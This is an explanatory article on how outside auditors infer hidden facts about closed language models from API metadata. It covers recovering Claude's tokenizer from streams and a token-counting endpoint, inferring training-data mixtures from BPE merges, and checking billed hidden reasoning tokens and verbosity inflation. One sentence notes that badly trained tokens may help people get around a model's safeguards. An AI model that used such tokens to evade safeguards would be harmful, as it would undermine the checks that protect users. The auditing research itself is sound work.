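# What outside auditors can learn about closed models from serving metadata

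## What a model service sends back besides the answer

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which pieces of text are likely to come next. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and look inside it. Developers of closed models keep the weights and design private and sell only access to the model over the internet. Customers use a closed model through an API, the interface that lets their software send requests and receive responses.

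Serving metadata is the information, other than the meaning of the text, that comes with a model's answer or that a user can measure during the exchange. The text arrives in pieces of a certain size, with a count of the tokens the provider bills and the reason the output ended. Some services also return the probability the model assigned to each token, and users can time the exchange themselves. Outside auditors, who examine a model without working for its developer, often have only this metadata and the answers to work with.

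### One request from start to finish

The service first uses a fixed scheme called a tokenizer to split the request into tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes in one step. The tokenizer usually keeps a common word as one token and splits a rare word into several. In an example in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" has nine tokens, one for each of its seven words and two punctuation marks. Most of the word tokens include the preceding space.

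The model also receives tokens that the customer never typed, because services add formatting to a request before passing it to the model. In September 2024, for *How streaming LLM APIs work*, the programmer Willison sent "Tell me a joke" to OpenAI and Anthropic, and both billed 11 input tokens for the four words. According to Anthropic's *Messages*, this formatting is why token counts will not match the visible text one-to-one and why even an empty answer has an output count above zero.

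The model then processes the whole prompt, largely in parallel, in a step called prefill. (Anthropic's documentation also uses "prefill" for an unrelated practice, in which the customer writes the opening words of the answer.) If the prompt begins with text that the service has processed recently, it can reuse the stored result, and the repeated part then counts as cached tokens.

At the end of prefill the model has a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

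$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of the next token more or less random. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens has to continue "The sky is":

| Token | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Logprob, T = 1 | Probability, T = 0.5 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 3.0 | 70.5% | −0.349 | 87.9% | 54.7% |
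| clear | 2.0 | 25.9% | −1.349 | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| falling | 0.0 | 3.5% | −3.349 | 0.2% | 12.2% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. The logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is zero for a token that is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. At T = 1, the gap between two logprobs equals the gap between their logits, so "blue" leads "clear" by exactly 1 in both columns. The absolute level of the logits can't be recovered from the logprobs, because adding the same number to all three logits would not change any probability.

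Real logprobs look much the same. In OpenAI's example for the model GPT-6 Sol, the first token of the reply is "Hello" with a logprob of −0.317, and the runner-up is "Hi" with −1.319. These correspond to probabilities of about 73% and 27%, leaving under half a percent for the rest of the vocabulary. OpenAI returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and a chosen token outside the top 20 gets a placeholder value.

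Not every customer can get these numbers, so a method that needs logprobs won't work on every current model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, temperature and logprobs work only with the model's reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Anthropic's API reference of October 2026, *Crear un mensaje*, lists neither a temperature setting nor logprobs. Its June reference still listed temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1, but AWS's *Claude Fable 5* already said that the model accepted only a value of 1.0 or none at all on Amazon's cloud. Google Cloud documents both logprobs for each token and an average for the whole answer.

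The service draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next token. This loop, called decode, repeats until the model produces an end marker, the output reaches a length limit, or something else interrupts it, such as a call to an outside tool or a safety filter.

Many current models generate reasoning tokens during decode while working towards an answer. OpenAI hides the raw text of these tokens but bills for them. In the sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. Since the length limit covers both reasoning and visible tokens, a request can reach the limit before any visible text appears, and the customer still pays for it.

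The service can hold the text back until it is complete, or stream it in chunks as the model generates it. A chunk is not necessarily one token. In the streams that Willison captured, OpenAI sent a single word or punctuation mark at a time, while Anthropic's chunks varied from one word to a short phrase. Google's chunks were much larger, and its running count of output tokens went from 16 to 48, 112 and 149 over four chunks. OpenAI now adds random characters to each chunk by default. OpenAI's *Chat* explains that equal chunk sizes make it harder to infer the content from the traffic.

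Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. For a model that answers immediately, it consists mostly of network travel, queueing and prefill. If the model produces hidden reasoning first, the wait for visible text also includes the time spent decoding that reasoning.

The last item is the usage record, in which the provider states how many tokens the model read and wrote and how many it bills for. OpenAI sends it in the final chunk of a stream, but only if the customer requests it. Anthropic sends cumulative counts towards the end of the stream. The format has changed little over the years. The record Willison received in 2024 and the example for GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* both have prompt, completion and reasoning counts.

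### An example response

The table below shows an invented response to a customer who sent a long rental contract and asked whether the lease ends in May. It combines fields that a single provider might not return together. OpenAI, for example, would not return the logprobs alongside the reasoning tokens.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | example-model-2026-10-01 | The version that the provider names as having answered |
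| Chunks | "Yes", ". The lease", " ends on 31 May", "." | The answer as it arrived, in four pieces |
| Input tokens | 1,840 | Contract, question and the service's own formatting |
| Cached tokens | 1,536 | The part of the input that the service had processed before |
| Output tokens | 266 | Everything the model wrote, visible or hidden |
| Reasoning tokens | 256 | The hidden part of the output, leaving 10 for the answer |
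| Reason for stopping | stop | The model finished of its own accord; "length" would mean it hit the limit |
| Logprob of "Yes" | −0.105 | A probability of about 90% |
| Logprob of "No" | −2.41 | The runner-up, at about 9% |
| Time to first visible text | 2.9 seconds | Measured by the customer |
| Time to last text | 3.0 seconds | Measured by the customer |

The major providers' records are close to this. Anthropic's sample response has separate counts for ordinary input, cached input, output and thinking tokens, and Firebase, a Google platform for app developers, documents equivalent counts for Gemini models. Labels and conventions differ. Anthropic's input count excludes cached tokens, so a customer has to add them to get the total input, while OpenAI's input total already includes the cached tokens it lists separately.

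### Reported or measured

All but the last two rows of the table are values that the provider reports, such as token counts, logprobs, the stop reason and the model's name. The customer mostly has to take the provider's word for them. For example, nobody outside can recount reasoning tokens without seeing the reasoning. Even an honest count can be slightly off. Anthropic counts thinking tokens by running the tokenizer over the finished reasoning text, and notes that the result may differ slightly from the number the model generated. A provider can also stop reporting a value. OpenAI used to return a fingerprint of the "backend configuration" with each response so that customers could notice changes, but it now marks that field as deprecated.

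The user can time the response without the provider's cooperation, so the provider cannot misreport the timings. It can make them less informative by delaying or batching the text, and the network also adds noise. The user observes chunk boundaries directly too, but the provider decides where they fall.

### The model or the machinery around it

A slow answer may come from a large model, a busy server, older chips or a filter that pauses generation to check the text. OpenAI warns in *Using GPT-6* that some requests to its GPT-5.6 models take longer because generation pauses for several seconds mid-stream while classifiers, smaller programs that look for misuse, review the output. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell faster service for some models under the same model name, so estimating a model's size from speed alone would give a different result at each price.

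Token counts and logprobs reflect the model more directly, because they come from its tokenizer and its own scores. The serving system can also affect them. At temperature zero the most likely token should always be chosen, yet Anthropic cautions that results even then "will not be fully deterministic". Rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the answers diverge.

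### A customer account or granted access

An auditor with a customer account sees what any paying user sees. This helps because the auditor tests the service that the public gets, and the provider has no particular reason to treat the account differently. But the provider decides which metadata fields to return and may withdraw them, and the auditor must follow its terms of use.

An auditor with specially granted access may get much more, such as a model before its release, internal documents, logs, the hidden reasoning, or a direct answer to a question about the design. Giving different people different, controlled kinds of access is called structured access. The term covers a wide range of arrangements, and some grant only narrow access. Anthropic says it offers Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model for cybersecurity and biology research, only through "trusted access programs". Admission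 to such a programme lets someone use the model but doesn't by itself show them how it works.

### The internals at stake

People trying to learn what a closed model's API doesn't reveal repeatedly look for the same eight facts about the model or its service. Providers keep these facts secret mostly for commercial reasons and partly for security.

| Internal | Why a developer withholds it | Why an evaluator might want it |
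|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | It hints at which languages and kinds of text the developer favoured | To check billed counts and recognise related models |
| Width (hidden dimension): the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model | It is a basic design choice that rivals could copy | To notice that a different model has taken over |
| Depth: the number of layers a token passes through | Together with width it gives away the approximate size | To judge how much computation goes into each token |
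| Parameter count: the number of weights | It exposes running costs and so profit margins | To compare models of like scale, or spot a smaller stand-in |
| Attention design: how the model draws on earlier tokens | Savings here are a competitive advantage | To know where long documents may cause errors |
| Numerical precision: how finely the service stores and computes numbers | Coarser numbers are cheaper, and customers might object | To know whether tests at one precision hold at another |
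| Hidden instructions: text the provider adds to every request | Users who know the rules can work around them | To separate trained behaviour from instructed behaviour |
| Version served | The developer wants to update or reroute without notice | To know which model a test result applies to |

Providers disclose some of this information piecemeal. Anthropic tells customers that Claude Fable 5.1 has the same tokenizer as Claude Fable 5, which helps them predict their bills but doesn't reveal what the tokenizer is. When Willison requested "gpt-4o-mini" in 2024, the response was labelled with a dated version of that model. An auditor can record such a label but needs other evidence to confirm it.

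None of these signals directly shows a model's weights, training data or intentions. Logprobs come closest to the weights because the low-rank structure of a model's outputs links them to the model's width, but the width is a single number describing a model with billions of weights. A count of 1,024 reasoning tokens gives the length of the reasoning but not its content. Logprobs are also easy to misread as beliefs. Google Cloud recommends them for finding potential "hallucinations" (confident-sounding falsehoods), and a low value can be a useful warning. But the 90% in the invented response is only the probability of the word "Yes" at that point in the text. A model can give 90% to a false answer, and each wording of a true answer can get a low probability because the model spreads its probability over several of them.

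Auditors must infer a model's internal details from the signals a service returns, and these inferences can be wrong without anyone noticing. Measuring how often they are wrong requires ground truth, an independently known correct answer. For a closed model, auditors usually have to test the method first on models whose design is public, or ask the developer to confirm the result.

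## Stream chunks and token counts: recovering the tokenizer

Every request to a language model passes through its tokenizer, and every bill depends on it, so outsiders have plenty of evidence about this part of a closed model. They don't need that evidence when the developer publishes the tokenizer. OpenAI has done so for its GPT models so that customers can estimate costs in advance, and according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), several major developers do the same to make billing transparent. Anthropic published a tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2, but *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that Claude 3 came with a different, closed one. In June 2026, *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of how many tokens African languages require, had to leave out two model families, Claude and Gemini, because their tokenizers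 were not public. For these models, an outsider has to work from the stream or from token counts.

### Boundaries and counts

If a service streams one token at a time, the user sees where each token begins and ends, whereas a token count gives only the number of tokens. Suppose the nine-letter word "tokenizer" is encoded as three tokens. Splitting it into three pieces takes two cuts among the eight gaps between letters, so the count leaves $\binom{8}{2} = 28$ possible splits. A stream would show which split is correct, which might be "tok", "en", "izer". For a text of 100 characters and 25 tokens, the count leaves more than $10^{22}$ possible splits.

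Token counts are more useful in bulk because the tokenizer applies the same rules to every text, so each new count rules out some vocabularies. If a string counts as exactly one token, once the tokens from the service's own formatting are subtracted, that string must be in the vocabulary. An outsider can therefore learn which tokens exist without seeing where any token begins or ends, though this takes a great many counts.

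### Claude 3, one token at a time

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, Rando and Tramèr showed in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* that the model's streamed output revealed token boundaries. They had the model repeat strings and looked at the pieces in which the answer arrived. To check whether the pieces were simply words, they tried "asdfasdfasdf", which has no spaces, and it still arrived in several small pieces.

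That ruled out words, and the length limit then showed that the pieces were tokens. With a maximum of one token the model wrote "as", and with a maximum of two it wrote "asdf", which matched the chunks. The billed count was also always three higher than the number of text tokens Rando and Tramèr had seen. They suggested that the extra three might include markers for the start and end of the text. The constant gap is good evidence that each chunk held one token, because the gap would have varied from text to text if some chunks had held two.

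They called the result the worst tokenizer because splitting any text meant paying for the model to write it out. They also said it was "unclear how faithful" the result was, but thought it was very likely a close approximation. One reason for caution is that a model can split a string into different tokens when writing it than the tokenizer does when reading it.

Anthropic no longer seems to stream single tokens. Some of its chunks in Willison's September 2024 captures were already whole phrases, and according to the documentation of a November 2026 tool, discussed below, Claude "does not expose token boundaries". Of the three providers in Willison's captures, only OpenAI sent pieces small enough to be single tokens, and its tokenizer was already public, so there was nothing to recover. The captures are two years old, and a provider can change its chunking at any time.

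### A vocabulary from a public counter

Around the start of November 2024, Anthropic opened a token-counting endpoint, an address where software can send a text and get back its token count. *Claude Token Counter* describes a small web page that Willison built on it within days. The endpoint is free, but Anthropic limits customers to between 5,000 and 20,000 requests per minute, depending on usage tier.

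In February 2026, a programmer going by rohangpta published *ctoc*, which includes a Claude token counter that works offline. The counter contains 36,495 tokens recovered with about 276,000 calls to the endpoint, which would take just under an hour at today's lowest rate limit. On 30 test files, its counts were off by about 4%. The usual rough methods, running OpenAI's tokenizer or dividing the byte count by four, undercounted by at least 20%.

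Some of that 4% may arise because the program always takes the longest token that fits. If the vocabulary contains "un", "unh", "app", "happy" and "y", the program cuts "unhappy" into "unh", "app" and "y", even though "un" and "happy" would need only two tokens.

*ctok*, from the GitHub account of the researcher Sander Land, searches for the smallest number of tokens that covers the whole text. Land describes the underlying research in *On the biology of Claude's tokenizer*. Before counting, the program rewrites the text with special markers for capital letters and for the beginnings and ends of words, so that a word and its capitalised form can share a token. Version 1.4.0, of November 2026, contains 48,813 pieces for the older Claude vocabulary and 15,283 for the newer one. Land compared its counts with recorded answers from Anthropic's endpoint:

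| Texts | Used to build the vocabulary? | Exact counts, older vocabulary | Exact counts, newer vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 350 languages | Yes | 962,053 of 962,054 | 962,054 of 962,054 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 501 languages | Yes, since August 2026 | 501 of 501 | 501 of 501 |
| Rosetta Code, main sample of programs | Yes | 1,741 of 1,741 | 1,741 of 1,741 |
| Rosetta Code, separate sample | No | 250 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
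| MultiPL-E, 22 programming languages | No | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

The most impressive results are in the rows with hundreds of languages, but they come from the same texts that Land used to choose the pieces. The few texts held back for testing are all computer code. Still, overfitting can't easily explain the Goldfish result, because there are about 20 texts for every piece in the older vocabulary and 63 for every piece in the newer one. A wrong set of rules would need errors that almost never changed a total.

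Exact token totals do not establish where the boundaries fall, because there can be several ways to cut a text into the same number of tokens. In these cases *ctok* picks the cut with the longest first token, and its documentation warns that this is not a claim about Anthropic's own segmentation. The evidence for its list of pieces is stronger, because each piece, apart from a few structural markers, has a recorded test in which it counted as one token. The list may be incomplete, so its length is not a measurement of the true vocabulary size.

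The documentation's example, "hello, world", shows how a token count can mislead. In the older vocabulary, the text takes three tokens and the formatting takes seven. On Claude Opus 4.8, the text takes four tokens because "hello" now splits into "h" and "ello", but the formatting takes only six. Both totals are 10, so an auditor who looked only at this count would miss a completely new vocabulary. Opus 4.7 has the same vocabulary as 4.8, but its total is 15 because the formatting takes 11 tokens.

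With enough texts, an auditor can separate these effects, and *ctok* sorts the Claude models into three families. The first runs from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6. The second contains only Opus 4.7. The third, which includes Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, uses the Opus 4.7 vocabulary with different formatting. Models within the third family differ in smaller ways. Token counts for Opus 5 exclude spaces at the end of a message, and counts for Opus 5.5 are two tokens higher than for Opus 5.

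Anthropic confirms that the Fable and Mythos models from 5 to 5.2 use the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7. Playcode's *real price of frontier models*, a software vendor's comparison, checked Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 against actual bills in September 2026 and found that they had the same tokenizer "to the token". Anthropic has not published the vocabulary, so outsiders can't check individual recovered tokens against it.

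### Costs after an update and across languages

Token counts alone are enough to answer questions about cost. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the price per token but changed the tokenizer, and said that the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) counted the tokens in Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions for the model. The prompt came to 7,335 tokens on Opus 4.7 and 5,039 on Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46, which is well above the stated range. For a 30-page PDF, the ratio was only 1.08.

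Willison also tried a large screenshot, which used three times as many tokens on the new model. The increase came from Opus 4.7 accepting images at higher resolution, not from the tokenizer. A small image used almost the same number of tokens on both models (314 against 310).

Real traffic covers a broader range of use, but the comparison is less controlled because the two models don't receive identical texts. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many different models, compared both models' token counts with those of its own tokenizer. It estimated that the new tokenizer produced 32–34% more tokens for prompts of over 10,000 tokens, and 42–45% more for shorter ones. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) reports a smaller increase in costs, 12–27%, with an exception for short prompts. Anthropic now tells customers to expect roughly 30% more tokens than on models before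 Opus 4.7, depending on the content.

A larger bill can come from longer reasoning as well as from a new tokenizer. According to the release announcement, quoted on Tokenomics, a site for comparing token use, Opus 4.7 also thinks more at higher effort levels and so produces more output tokens. An auditor can separate the two effects by counting the tokens in the same input on both models, because hidden reasoning affects only the output.

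The change affects evaluations as well as budgets. If a tester gives both models 100,000 tokens and the new tokenizer uses 30% more for the same text, the newer model can fit only about 77% as much text. Comparisons between developers have the same problem. On identical code files, Playcode counted 1.36 to 1.73 times as many tokens with Anthropic's newest tokenizer as with GPT's.

Token counts also vary by language. On a University of New Mexico teaching page, the sentence "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please" takes 13 tokens in English on GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude, but very different numbers in six other languages. The page attributes the gap to how much of each language was in the training data. Tokenizers merge letter sequences that are common in their training data, so speakers of rarer languages pay more for the same request and fit less text into the model's context.

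*The African Language Tax* excluded Claude and Gemini because their endpoints return a token count without the vocabulary, which according to the paper "makes independent auditability impossible". That is true for seeing how a Yoruba or Amharic word is split, but too strong for cost, since a customer can send the same text in two languages and compare the counts. *How much more you pay for non-English prompts* (Sobol, 2026) did this informally for Claude in fourteen European languages, using three texts translated with Google Translate.

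### Which models are related

A shared tokenizer suggests that two models are related, and a changed one suggests that the developer did more than adjust an existing model. Anthropic's tutorial *tokens and embeddings* describes a model as "locked to its tokenizer". During training, the model learns a separate list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and those lists would no longer match the text if the vocabulary changed. An outsider could therefore have inferred substantial new training from the change in token counts between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, even without an announcement.

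A changed vocabulary would not have shown that Anthropic had started from scratch, because developers can extend a vocabulary and continue training the old model. The Japanese company Rakuten did this to improve a model's Japanese, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found that the added tokens formed a visibly separate cluster in that model's weights.

A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because developers reuse each other's tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 uses the first 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and adds 27,744 of its own, though Llama 3 is not a version of GPT-3.5. Microsoft's Phi-2 and the independently developed GPT-J both use the GPT-2 tokenizer. Partial overlap is even weaker evidence than a full match. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared ten published vocabularies by the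 share of tokens they had in common, and the four smallest, from Google, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, formed a cluster. According to the paper, this is probably because all four drew on similar web text.

One case of lineage evidence from closed models doesn't depend on token counts. A leaked early version of Mistral's "medium" model suggested that the model might derive from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Land and Bartolo found that "medium" couldn't repeat certain strings that Llama 2 models also handle badly. Mistral's "large" model failed on strings typical of the company's own smaller models. It also occasionally produced control markers that later appeared in another Mistral model's published tokenizer. These results support the suspected lineages, but a shared tokenizer and similar training data could also explain them.

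### Badly trained tokens

The strings in the Mistral tests contain what Land and Bartolo call under-trained tokens. Developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A token that is common in the first collection may hardly occur in the second, in which case the model never learns to use it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in the GPT-2 vocabulary. When such a token appears in a prompt, the model may produce nonsense or be unable to repeat the token. These tokens matter to evaluators because they can break applications and may help people get around a model's safeguards.

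Land and Bartolo used open weights to find neglected tokens systematically. The numbers that represent a neglected token barely change in a useful direction during training, so they either stay close to zero or resemble those of known unused tokens. The researchers tested whether each model could repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary. Typically 0.1–1% of the whole vocabulary failed. When they tested every token in the open model OLMo, 191 of 49,575 failed, and the 2% shortlist had included 175 of them.

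This method needs the weights, so for closed models the researchers could only guess at candidates and test them. For OpenAI's models, they tested tokens that had failed in open models with the same tokenizer, and every OpenAI model before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. For Claude, they used the published Claude 2 tokenizer and confirmed some bad tokens in Claude 2.1. None of these tokens affected the Claude 3 models. This is consistent with Anthropic having changed the tokenizer, but Claude 3 could still have badly trained tokens of its own.

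### The mix of training data

The most ambitious inference uses the tokenizer to learn about the text its developer collected. It relies on byte-pair encoding (BPE), the procedure used to build most tokenizers. BPE starts with single bytes and merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in the training text into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and merges the most frequent one, repeating until the vocabulary is full. The result is a list of merges whose order depends on what was in the text.

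Hayase and colleagues turned each merge into an inequality. Let $\alpha_i$ be the unknown share of category $i$ (a language, say) in the training text, and let $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ be how often the pair $p$ occurs in a sample of that category just before merge number $t$. The pair that was actually merged, $m^{(t)}$, must have been at least as frequent in the mixture as every other pair:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m^{(t)}}^{(t)} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)} \quad \text{for all } p \ne m^{(t)}$$

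As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tokenizer's training text is a mixture of English, with share $a$, and computer code. Per thousand characters, "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in code, and a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 20 times in code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, $30a + 5(1-a) \ge 20(1-a)$, so English makes up at least a third of the text. Suppose it next merged the semicolon pair, ahead of "er", which occurs 24 times in English and 4 times in code. Then $20(1-a) \ge 24a + 4(1-a)$, so English makes up at most 40%. Two merges have narrowed the share to between 33% and 40%, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges. Since the samples never match the original text exactly, the real method lets the inequalities fail slightly and looks for the shares that violate them least.

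To test this, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on text mixtures whose proportions they knew. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points per language, compared with about 20 points for random guessing. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points. Accuracy also fell when the samples came from a different source than the training text. With ten languages, using Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers built from general web pages raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7. An outsider studying a commercial tokenizer also has samples from a different source, so the larger errors are more realistic.

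On published commercial tokenizers, the estimates mostly agreed with what was known. The method estimated 99.1% English for GPT-2, whose developers had filtered its data to English. It estimated 62.6% code for GPT-3.5, and its estimate of non-English text rose from 3.2% to 39.0% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had advertised as more multilingual. For the tokenizer of Claude 1 and 2, it estimated 57.5% code, 38.8% English and 3.7% other languages. Anthropic had disclosed very little about those models, so this was new information, but it came from a file that Anthropic had released.

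These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for the first Llama model, while the estimate from its tokenizer was 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer on a different, book-heavy collection. Even a single document can add tokens to the vocabulary. In the open StarCoder2 project, Land and Bartolo traced several tokens, including a Swiss German word, to one file of solutions to a Wordle game. A token's presence is therefore weak evidence of how much similar text the developer used.

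Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) went further in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, estimating how often individual tokens occurred in the hidden text. A token's number in the vocabulary reflects when it was merged, and the relation between that number and the token's frequency looks similar across languages and subjects. They learned this relation from known text and applied it to other tokenizers. The average error was about 3% of the true frequency in the best cases, and about 15% when the known text came from only one subject area, such as mathematics or Wikipedia.

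Both methods need information that token counts don't supply. Hayase and colleagues use the order of the merges, and Zhang and colleagues use the token numbers. The vocabularies recovered from Anthropic's counter have neither, so auditors can't apply either method to Claude 3 or its successors unless Anthropic publishes the tokenizer or gives them access to it.

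## Reasoning-token counts and length limits

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, the billed token count is often the only number outsiders have for judging how much work went into an answer. The hidden tokens can also make up most of the bill. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured four OpenAI reasoning models and found between 25 (o4-mini) and 46 (o3-mini) hidden tokens for every token of the answer.

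The answer does little to help an auditor check the reasoning-token count, because a one-line answer may follow three steps of reasoning or hundreds of failed attempts. Sun and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning tokens anyone can count. They trained small neural networks to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Depending on the subject, only 20–29% of the estimates were within 25% of the true number.

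### One bill, three explanations

Suppose a customer receives a 300-token answer and a bill for 4,300 output tokens. The other 4,000 tokens, 93% of the output, are hidden reasoning. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the customer pays 4.3 cents for the output, including 4 cents for text they never see.

The next day, the customer sends the same question, gets the same answer and pays for 5,500 output tokens. The hidden part has grown by 30%, from 4,000 to 5,200 tokens. The usage record would look the same under any of these explanations:

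| Explanation | Reasoning tokens written | Reasoning tokens billed | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider misreported the count | 4,000 | 5,200 | The reasoning text, or proof of its length |
| The provider made the model write more than it needed | 5,200 | 5,200 | The usual length without the provider's intervention |
| The model happened to reason for longer | 5,200 | 5,200 | Many repetitions of the same request |

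A provider that pads the hidden text with filler is misreporting the token count, because the model did not write the filler while working on the question. If the provider instead tells the model to think in more steps, the count is correct and the customer pays for real computation. Longer reasoning often improves answers, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the provider wanted better results or more revenue.

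Models choose tokens partly at random, so reasoning-token counts can vary between identical requests without any dishonesty. An auditor can therefore infer little from one large bill. A higher average over hundreds of identical requests would need another explanation, but it could be innocent, such as a new model version that reasons for longer.

Misreported token counts can be expensive for evaluators. One run of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark with OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), misreporting the hidden tokens by 30% could have cost the customer more than $12,000.

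### Sampling the hidden reasoning

Customers could check the reasoning-token count if providers showed the reasoning, but competitors could then use it to train their own models. Anthropic returned Claude Opus 4's full reasoning in encrypted form, so customers couldn't count the tokens themselves. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) proposes that the provider show only samples of the reasoning to an independent auditor.

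The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses a program the auditor has chosen to convert each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each token, it then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the underlying data changes, and combines the hashes in pairs until a single code remains. The auditor receives this code, so the provider can't alter the record afterwards without detection. When a customer questions a bill, the auditor requests the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens and checks that they match the code.

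This check catches token counts that don't correspond to any text, but filler would still pass. The auditor therefore also runs two small classifiers, one to estimate whether the sampled tokens fit their block and another to estimate whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the scores are too low, the auditor samples more blocks, and flags the response if no round passes.

To test CoIn, the researchers took DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on medical, programming, mathematical and general questions and added fabricated tokens. They copied some from the same reasoning and others from the reasoning on a different question. The best average detection rate, 94.7%, came when there were three times as many fabricated tokens as original ones. When a tenth of the tokens were fabricated, the detection rate was 40.1%.

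The classifiers would also wrongly reject some reasoning from honest providers. The one that compares blocks with the answer accepted only 87.9% of genuine blocks, perhaps partly because real reasoning includes dead ends. When the researchers gave the misjudged blocks to a language model, it also rejected 36.7% of the genuine ones. A whole audit's error rate can differ from the rate for single blocks because the auditor can sample more blocks before deciding.

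CoIn works only if the provider cooperates, but providers have reasons to refuse. If the auditor wrongly flags a provider, the provider has to disclose the original reasoning to clear itself. Even a successful audit reveals some information. With 256-token blocks, the auditor saw the embeddings of 38% of an honest response's blocks on average. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the text from such samples, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording.

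### Predicting the hidden length

Wang and colleagues trained small language models to predict the number of reasoning tokens from a prompt and its answer, without sampling each response's reasoning. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 33% of the true number. The best model for each subject was correct 88% of the time on general questions, 65% on programming, 64% on mathematics and 60% on medicine. Using the text improved accuracy, since a network given only the lengths was correct 68% of the time on general questions and 27% on mathematics.

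A 33% tolerance allows substantial overcharging. Even if the auditor correctly predicted 4,000 tokens for the example, any count up to 5,320 would fall within it, including the disputed 5,200.

The method is more useful across many requests, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. For one model, the predicted total for a dataset was off by 5–8% in three subjects and by 17% in medicine. An auditor could therefore notice a provider that routinely inflates its token counts by 30%, but would probably miss one that inflates them by 5%.

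The predictor also has to learn from example outputs from the provider's own model, and the provider would have to release these with the reasoning included. If the model already reasoned for longer than necessary in those examples, the predictor would learn to treat that length as normal.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues found in *Token Inflation* (2026) that passing such checks does not prove that the model generated the billed tokens. Proving this would require evidence that the provider does not control, such as a cryptographic proof of the computation.

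### Answers that are longer than they need to be

A provider can also raise bills by making the model wordier, even if it counts tokens accurately and hides no text. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this, ranging from a hidden instruction to retraining, on four open models. On multiple-choice questions, each method made the answers at least ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points. Customers might not notice, depending on the method. A language model acting as judge rated 97% of the answers natural with a hidden instruction, but only 25% after retraining.

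The researchers' test for this kind of inflation relies on the end marker that stops an answer. All five interventions made the model much less likely to produce it. Once the probability was low, a second intervention lowered it only slightly further. An auditor can therefore send each question twice, once as it is and once with a request to set out the steps, and compare the two lengths:

$$R = \frac{\max(L_1 - L_0,\ 0)}{L_0 + 1}$$

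Here $L_0$ is the length of the ordinary answer and $L_1$ is the length of the answer to the extended request. If an honest service goes from 100 to 250 tokens, $R$ is about 1.5. If a service has stretched the ordinary answer to 1,000 tokens and the request adds the same 150, $R$ is only 0.15.

A question scores one point if $R$ is below a fixed threshold and two if the answer didn't grow. The auditor asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least three out of six.

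The 85.1% detection rate is the rate of alarms averaged over tests in which the share of lengthened answers ranged from none to all. Chen and colleagues varied this share because a provider might lengthen only some answers to avoid attention. The chance of catching a particular provider is lower if it rarely lengthens answers and higher if it usually does. Results also varied by model and method, from 63% to 91%. With 50 questions instead of 20, the average rose to 94.4%.

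The false positive rate averaged below 2% with each of three ordinary configurations: no system prompt, a general instruction to be helpful, and a safety instruction. The highest rate was 7.3%, for one model with the helpfulness instruction.

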